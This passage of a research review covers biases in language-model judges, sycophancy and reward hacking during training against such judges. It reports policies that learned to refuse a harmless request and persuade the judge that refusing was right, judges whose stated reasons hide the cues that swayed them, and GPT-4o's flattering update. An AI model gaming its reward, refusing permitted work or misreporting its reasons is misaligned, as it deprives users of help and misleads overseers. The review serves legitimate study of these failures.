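GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5 (a set of Reddit questions and answers) and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt labeled each text with a source or a date, such as "written recently (in 2025)". Each row of the table lists two labels. It shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text in a pair when that text had the first label and the other text had the second than when the labels were swapped.

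| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 against 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human expert against unknown source | 18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Human against unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human against language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model against unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These are net figures, so more verdicts may have changed than the table shows. If swapping the dates moved GPT-4o towards the newer label in 35 pairs and away from it in 5, the table would show 30. With 100 pairs, a net shift of five or less can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even if every change went in the same direction.

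In the study's 34 labelled runs of 100 pairs each, no explanation mentioned a label. The judges wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Some of the shifts may be reasonable. An explanation from 1950 could be out of date, and both judges reacted more strongly to dates on explanations than on stories, where age should matter less. But a judge that marked an answer down for its age should have given that as a reason, and neither did. The prompt's instruction to consider correctness and clarity, and its request for only a brief reason, may have discouraged them from mentioning age.

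The order of the output is a bigger limitation. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict first and the reason second. In the notation used earlier for a judge's reasoning $J$ and verdict $v$, this gives

$$P(v, J \mid x) = P(v \mid x) \cdot P(J \mid x, v)$$

The verdict doesn't depend on the explanation $J$, because the judge writes $J$ afterward and can only use it to justify a choice it has already made. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting explanations written after the verdict, but it doesn't test a judge that reasons first.

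### Collecting evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared explanations written after the verdict with evidence written before it. Their framework holds the texts $X$ fixed, changes an irrelevant cue $C$, and asks whether the verdict $r$ and the explanation $e$ stay the same on average:

$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = E[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

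Here $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. The second condition covers judges that keep their verdict but rewrite their reasons to suit the label, which a count of changed verdicts would miss. It is a poor definition of honesty, though, because a judge that writes "I am ignoring the label" or admits to following it has also changed its explanation in response to the label.

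The researchers gave five small open models 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of a document. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so neither should have been clearly better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarization program. A third set of labels, the placebo, looked credible but carried no information.

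The judges worked under three prompts. The ordinary one asked for a verdict and an explanation. The second added four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency. The third made the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then use those notes to score the summaries without changing the notes. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary, chose the second, or declared a tie.

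| Labels | Ordinary prompt | With criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540, 460, 0 | 97, 63, 840 | 34, 29, 937 |
| True | 1,000, 0, 0 | 680, 105, 215 | 39, 36, 925 |
| Swapped | 800, 200, 0 | 683, 107, 210 | 39, 38, 923 |
| Placebo | 960, 40, 0 | 540, 220, 240 | 39, 33, 928 |

The labels had a large effect under the first two prompts, but Gemma doesn't seem to have based its choices on their meaning. If it preferred summaries labelled as a language model's work, swapping the labels should have moved its choices to the second summary. Instead, its choices moved to the first summary with both the true and the swapped labels. Under the ordinary prompt, Mistral-7B chose the first summary all 1,000 times with both sets of labels. Tapwal and colleagues report that they randomized the order of the summaries, so it is unclear why both sets of labels would favour the same one.

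Having the judge write its evidence first almost removed the effect. But the judge then declared a tie more than nine times in ten, and a judge that always declared a tie would pass this test perfectly. A tie is usually the right verdict for near-identical summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the method would protect a judge when one answer is true and the other is false. It also doesn't show that reasoning before the verdict is useless without locked notes, because the published prompt with criteria still puts the verdict before the explanation.

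To measure rationalization, Tapwal and colleagues took cases where the verdict stayed the same and compared the explanations written with and without labels. They turned each explanation into a vector and calculated

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{2}$$

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for opposite ones. They report average values of about 0.75 to 0.81. By this formula, the cosine would be between −0.5 and −0.62, so the two explanations would be further apart than unrelated vectors, whose value is 0.5. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, and the figures may be on another scale.

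The study's test of confident tone is closer to approval bias, and its figures are more believable. Making one summary more assertive without changing its facts moved the ordinary prompt's verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations for unchanged verdicts differed by 0.13 to 0.18, and 48% to 67% of explanations used wording that matched the cue. A judge may therefore describe certainty as "precision". With the evidence-first prompt, verdicts moved by at most 2 percentage points, and 18% to 26% of explanations matched the cue. The study used one run per condition and gives no confidence intervals.

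### Reasoning before an answer

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* examines reasoning that comes before the decision, though in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Feng and colleagues gave six models about 3,000 questions with known answers and a similar number with no single right answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the suggestion came from a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model switched to a suggested wrong answer on questions it got right without a suggestion.

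| Model | User, no reasoning | User, reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

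Reasoning helped five of the six models, in some cases a great deal, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to give in.

The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the reasoning of the three smallest models. When reasoning corrected an answer that had been sycophantic without it, the text most often didn't mention the suggestion. The models openly rejected the professor's suggestion more often than the user's, but even then, open rejection was less common than leaving the suggestion out. So when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a cue, the model may have successfully corrected for the cue or may have been influenced by it.

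On questions with a known answer, when a model adopted the suggested answer, its reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, until the conclusion. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that favoured the suggestion. On questions without a right answer, it usually listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks.

A reader can notice that a judge's reasoning doesn't support its verdict without knowing that the prompt contained a suggestion. One-sided reasoning is harder to spot because every statement in it may be true. For example, a judge comparing two pieces of advice about leaving a secure job to start a business can defend the more flattering one by listing only the real benefits of starting a business. The style of the reasoning offers little help, since its length, sentence structure and sentiment barely changed when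 the prompt contained a suggestion.

Feng and colleagues also estimated which answer the three models favoured at ten points during their reasoning. They used a tool called the Tuned Lens, which translates a model's activations at an intermediate layer into scores for the next token, and calculated

$$\Delta L = \text{score of the original answer} - \text{score of the suggested answer}$$

In cases where reasoning corrected the sycophancy, $\Delta L$ began on the side of the suggestion and moved towards the original answer. In cases where reasoning introduced the sycophancy, it moved the other way. The researchers conclude that reasoning can change a decision and doesn't merely justify one fixed at the start. Part of the pattern comes from how they grouped the cases, since the model's answers with and without reasoning defined the groups and largely determine where each curve should begin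 and end.

The rates in the table don't predict how often judges give in, because a judge compares two finished answers, and the cue may be a flattering sentence in one of them instead of a direct suggestion. The kinds of failure are more likely to carry over to judges, since a general-purpose model prompted to judge writes its reasoning in much the same way. One-sided reasoning could be more common in judges whose training rewards only a match with the preference label.

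### Looking inside the judge

A judge's activations may still contain traces of a cue that its written reasons leave out. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They added favourable and unfavourable versions of seven kinds of cue to answers to 4,500 questions. Llama-3.1-8B, their main judge, gave the unaltered answers an average score of 5.84.

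| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon: most reviewers rated the answer highly, or few did | 5.38 | 4.28 |
| Authority: invented citation, or markers for missing citations | 5.86 | 5.05 |
| Refinement: carefully revised, or raw AI output | 6.61 | 5.27 |

An unfavourable majority lowered an answer's score by about a point and a half, but a favourable one also lowered it by almost half a point. Invented citations barely raised scores, while markers for missing citations lowered them by 0.79. People who compared the altered answers with the originals rated them about equal in quality.

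Xu and colleagues looked for where these effects arise by studying cases in which a cue had moved the score at least two points the expected way. They recorded the activations at the last prompt token with and without the cue, and used the differences to estimate a direction $v$ for each bias. Different biases became easier to tell apart in the later layers. The clearest published example is the separation between claims of careful revision and hostile descriptions of the author. A single direction is a simplification because each bias occupied roughly three to five dimensions, and two families of estimation methods agreed only moderately (cosines of 0.55 to 0.65).

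The researchers then added a multiple of the direction to the activation $h$ at one layer, without changing the text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The table shows how many points the score distribution moved when they used the direction for the bias itself, directions for other biases, or random directions of the same size.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Other biases' directions | Random directions |
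|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A random change of the same size had little effect, so the directions are at least partly specific to scoring. Directions for other biases had about two-fifths of the effect, which suggests that the directions share a component that may just lower scores in general. The strongest intervention also disturbed the ranking of the answers. After the bandwagon shift, the correlation between the new and original rankings was only 0.58.

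Subtracting the direction from answers with an unfavourable cue moved scores back towards normal. On cases not used to estimate the direction, this closed 54% of the gap for authority cues and 51% for bandwagon cues. Having a language model rewrite the answer more neutrally closed 11% and 9%. These results show that the directions can control the score, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that the judge normally relies on them.

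Activations could also help to flag suspect verdicts. A linear model given the judge's activations predicted which scores an unfavourable cue would lower, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it hadn't seen (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model given only text reached 0.63, but that text included nothing specific to the judge, so the result doesn't show how well the judge's own written reasons would predict the same thing.

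The judges in the activation experiments wrote no reasons because their prompt asked for a single number, so the study can't show whether a bias in the activations would also appear in a chain of thought. Its only evidence about written reasoning is a comparison of prompts for GPT-4.1, in which reasoning before scoring didn't protect the model from unfavourable cues. Under strict grading instructions, these cues lowered its scores by an average of 0.35 points when it reasoned first and 0.36 when it didn't. Under lenient instructions, the drops were 0.86 and 0.75.

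### What a reader can do with the reasons

How much silence tells a reader depends on how often the judge would admit to being swayed. Suppose a cue decides a share $p$ of verdicts, and the judge mentions it in a share $m$ of those and never otherwise. If the reasons don't mention the cue, the probability that it decided the verdict is

$$\frac{p(1 - m)}{1 - pm}$$

With $p = 0.3$, close to the effect of dates on GPT-4o, and $m = 0$, as in *The Silent Judge*, the probability stays at 30%. If the judge mentioned the influence half the time, the probability would fall only to about 18%.

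Reasons are more useful for finding errors that a reader can check. Anyone who read Qwen3-8B's comparison of the two all-capitals letters could see that it contradicted its own count. A developer whose model loses a comparison can dispute specific claims, such as a reported fault that isn't in the answer, but a scalar score contains no such claims. Vague praise can also suggest what to test. If a judge keeps calling confident answers "precise", a researcher can rewrite them in a hesitant tone and see whether the verdicts change.

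The rewriting is what would establish the bias in that case, and it works just as well on a scalar reward model.

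## What happens when models are trained against these judges

A person can read a judge's reasons for a few hundred verdicts, but a single reinforcement learning run may involve more than a million, and the answers change as training goes on. A fixed test uses answers that researchers collected in advance, whereas in training the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including anything the judge overrates. High scores usually go with real quality early in training, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. Reward hacking means raising the score in this way without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

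If a judge overrates a false answer, training can make that answer common even when the starting model rarely writes it. In the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Suppose a judge errs only on one kind of false answer, which it scores one point above all others, and the starting model writes that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A fixed test with 1,000 of the model's answers would include about one such answer, so the judge would look almost perfect. After training, the policy would write the false answer about 13% of the time at $\beta = 5$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 10$.

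### Policies trained with and without a judge's reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of judge as rewards. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores stood in for the truth. It scored about 164,000 answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the results. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's chain of thought as well as its score. They then went through GRPO with the reward

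$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the gold score. A judge that is three points off still gets 0.89. An invalid score gets −1, and this second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly.

The non-reasoning judges are language models that learned absolute scores, whereas Bradley-Terry reward models learn from preferences between pairs. Each judge's reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge put on each. Like scalar reward models, these judges score an answer without writing about it, and Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on reward models found a similar pattern of reward hacking. But the experiment did not test a Bradley-Terry model.

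The researchers then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score their answers to 1,000 new requests. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the highest possible score from the judge they were trained against. Their gold scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the fall either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the largest judge.

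Reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to solve the problem, based on the gold score alone. The gold scores kept rising along with the training reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found another cause for the sudden improvement. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that help people succeed, the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge refused this harmless request and surrounded the refusal with text designed to persuade a judge that refusing was right. The policy used the same strategy consistently across the 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

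The gold judge had instructions to look for answers written to manipulate it and to give them very low scores. In the published example, the judge's chain of thought shows it accepting the answer's false account of the task, finding no manipulation and giving the answer a 9. Anyone who compared this reasoning with the user's request would notice the mistake, but nobody made that comparison during training. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still missed it.

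The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below o3 (92.4%). On hard technical prompts, with o3-mini as the opponent, it scored only 39.1%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the strategy may depend partly on the starting model.

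A smaller experiment used judges that compare two answers. The policy trained against a reasoning judge of this type scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3. Its answers misstated what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as real and penalize the opposing answer for not meeting them. The benchmark's instructions for hard prompts tell GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the other two, so reasoning before the verdict did not prevent this error.

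### What agreement on a fixed test failed to predict

Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares these figures with the results of training the policies. "Distilled" judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, while "RL only" judges reasoned but learned only from a reward for matching the gold judge's scores.

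| Judge used as the reward | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, RL only | 85.1 | Did not stay high |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 86.0 | Did not stay high |
| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
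| 8B, distilled from low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted the gold scores of policies trained against it. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, yet its policies got much lower gold scores. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained only with RL agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but their policies got very different gold scores.

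The rubrics in the second row are lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each request. They raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but did not stop policies from exploiting the trained version. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens per answer, and policies did best with the high-effort judge. But reasoning alone was not enough. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that was prompted to reason but not trained on the gold judge's scores soon gave its policies high rewards, while their gold scores improved only a little. With a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores declined, though less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

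Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge learns more from the gold judge's reasoning than from its scores alone. Their results also fit a less encouraging explanation. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may learn its weaknesses too, so answers that exploit those weaknesses get high scores from both. A non-reasoning judge has different weaknesses, and the gold judge can detect answers that exploit them. The content of the high-scoring answers favors this second explanation, at least for the late surge in gold scores. This explanation also implies that the failure is harder to catch with reasoning judges, because a developer who checked the policy with the stronger gold judge would see excellent results.

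The experiment tests approval bias only indirectly, because the labels came from a language model and the policies learned to persuade a judge rather than flatter a user. Still, including claims of quality in an answer is similar to using a confident tone, and a judge that accepts those claims without checking them makes the same mistake as o3-mini, which accepted an advertisement's statement about its own length.

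### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Some verifiers accept answers with no mathematical content, as Huang and colleagues found, but a list of such flaws doesn't show which of them matter in training, because a policy can learn only from answers it actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a measure they call exposure. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiply the share of the starting policy's responses that take this form, $\hat{p}$, by the share of such answers that the judge accepts as correct, its false-positive rate (FPR). With 256 responses in each training step,

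$$\text{expected rewarded responses per step} = 256 \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

If a policy writes one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts half of those answers, about five per step earn a reward. If the policy writes another kind only 0.3% of the time, fewer than one per step earns a reward, even if the judge accepts 90% of them. The measure predicts that the policy will exploit the more common kind first.

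The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy, seven language models as judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer. On its own, the policy wrote only 19 such answers in about 175,000 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on data in which each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs, so the same kind of answer could be common in one and rare in another while the judge stayed equally likely to accept it. Each run then trained the policy on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate rule-based checker identified accepted answers that were wrong. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once the share of test answers exploiting it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

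Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Of exposure's two factors, the judge's false-positive rate alone predicted the right flaw in 6 of those runs, and the policy's habits alone in only 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors predicted different flaws. They recorded their predictions beforehand, and exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit, and roughly when, in all six.

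A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether a policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a verifier with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that verifier was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter verifier that gives only a verdict, accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A verifier therefore does not need to write out reasons to resist this type of attack.

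Newer models vary in how often they accept worthless answers. With its reasoning off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind of worthless answer on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the other kinds. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems, which the researchers considered too rare to justify a training run.

All the exploitation happened on problems the starting policy usually got wrong. GRPO explains why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

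$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1 - q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted response's group-normalized advantage is 1.62 when the judge accepts two of eight responses and 0.72 when it accepts five. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be one of the few in its group to receive a reward, so the update reinforces it strongly.

This also leads to a better version of the measure, which subtracts the judge's overall acceptance rate $q_0$ from the false-positive rate before multiplying by $\hat{p}$, then divides by $\sqrt{q_0(1 - q_0)}$. A kind of answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Shapira and colleagues give a similar condition, in which agreement with a false belief grows only if it earns more reward than the average answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of answers that flatter the user and repeat a myth. Training should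 make these answers rarer on easy questions, where the verifier accepts 70% of all answers, but more common on hard ones, where it accepts 20%, even though it rejects most of the flattering answers.

Nobody has tested this prediction for flattery, and the audit has limits. It covers one small policy, mathematics problems and flaws that researchers already knew about and planted. It predicts the first flaw a policy exploits but not what comes next. In some runs, the policy later switched to a second kind of answer that the judge accepted even more often. In the two runs where researchers used a rule to block the flaw the policy had first exploited, it exploited another instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Approval bias might be easier to audit in one respect, because researchers wouldn't have to plant the behavior. Chat models already agree with users' false beliefs fairly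 often.

### Rewards built from rubrics

An audit finds a flaw in a finished judge. Rubric-based rewards try to make the judge's priorities visible from the start. A language model scores each answer on many separate criteria, and a program adds up the scores:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i \beta_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of answer $y$ on criterion $i$, and the weight $\beta_i$ determines how much that criterion counts. If sycophancy is one of the criteria, a developer can see from the sign of its weight whether the reward encourages it.

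Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) built a reward of this kind from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. They turned the document into 329 criteria and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of answers on these criteria, and also ranked the same answers by how well they followed the constitution, with its full text in the prompt. The researchers then weighted the criteria to best reproduce each model's rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two answers.

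Gemma's instructions discouraged sycophancy, but its rankings produced a reward with a positive weight on it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so only one of the three judges failed this way. Gemma's positive weight is also somewhat ambiguous, because a weight shows the effect of one criterion when the other 88 scores stay the same. The sycophancy score may have been a proxy for some quality that Gemma's rankings favored and the other criteria measured badly. Either way, a policy trained on this reward would have had an incentive to agree with users.

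The first version of the rubric's sycophancy criterion looked for signs such as praising language, but praise is sometimes deserved. In the final version, the grader can remove the user's opinion from the prompt, get a second response from the same model, and compare the two. If the model calls a poem excellent in both responses, its praise doesn't count as sycophantic. The reward therefore includes the standard test for bias in judges.

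The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r' = r - \beta_{\text{syc}} \cdot \sigma \cdot (g_{\text{sycophancy}} + g_{\text{independence}})$$

The parameter $\beta_{\text{syc}}$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\sigma$ puts it on the same scale as the reward. The second score, $g_{\text{independence}}$, measures "performative independence", or moving away from the user's view to seem independent. Some of the methods described earlier may teach a judge to penalize answers for agreeing with the user even when the user is right, and including this score avoids that problem.

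To test the penalty, the researchers had models review the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings, on a five-point scale, measures sycophancy. For each training text, they generated one review for every possible rating and fine-tuned the model on the review with the highest reward. Increasing the penalty reduced the gap substantially for all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, although the models were trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. It didn't disappear, partly because the grader sometimes scored a more sycophantic review as less sycophantic.

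In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues tested whether a rubric can limit what a reward learns from biased labels. They had models recommend jobs to people with male or female names, and changed a growing share of the preference labels to favor stereotypical recommendations. Scalar reward models fine-tuned on these labels, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, passed the bias on to the policies trained on them. The rubric-based reward passed on very little. Its criterion for discrimination records whether a model treats men and women differently but not the direction of the difference, so no weight on that criterion can reward stereotypes specifically.

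That protection doesn't extend to sycophancy, because the rubric measures it directly and biased labels can give it a positive weight, as Gemma's rankings did. To prevent this, the researchers fix the sign of each weight in advance, so the labels determine how much a criterion matters but not whether it counts for or against a response. This may be the method's most useful feature for countering approval bias, since the signs don't depend on raters having preferred the truth.

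These results come from much weaker optimization than Liu and colleagues used. The reward was only used to choose among a few prepared answers, so the policy could not search for new ones that the grader would overrate. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning might lead to reward hacking, and that policies can exploit any behavior the rubric leaves out. Rubrics didn't prevent reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but there they were only instructions to a judge that still gave one overall score.

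### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of approval bias reaching a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

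OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

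A weighted sum can start to favor flattering answers without any of its parts getting worse. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 1, the honest answer gets the higher total only while user feedback has a weight below 0.6. These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its weights or said whether its main signal came from a scalar model or a reasoning judge. A better judge could have penalized the flattery more, but it would not have changed the feedback signal, which came directly from users.

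OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness as the reward. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, as one would expect from a model trained partly on user approval. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

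OpenAI first reduced the problem by changing the model's system prompt, then restored the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its core training methods to steer models away from sycophancy. In a later account, it said it would also make sycophancy tests part of the release process and block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials look good.
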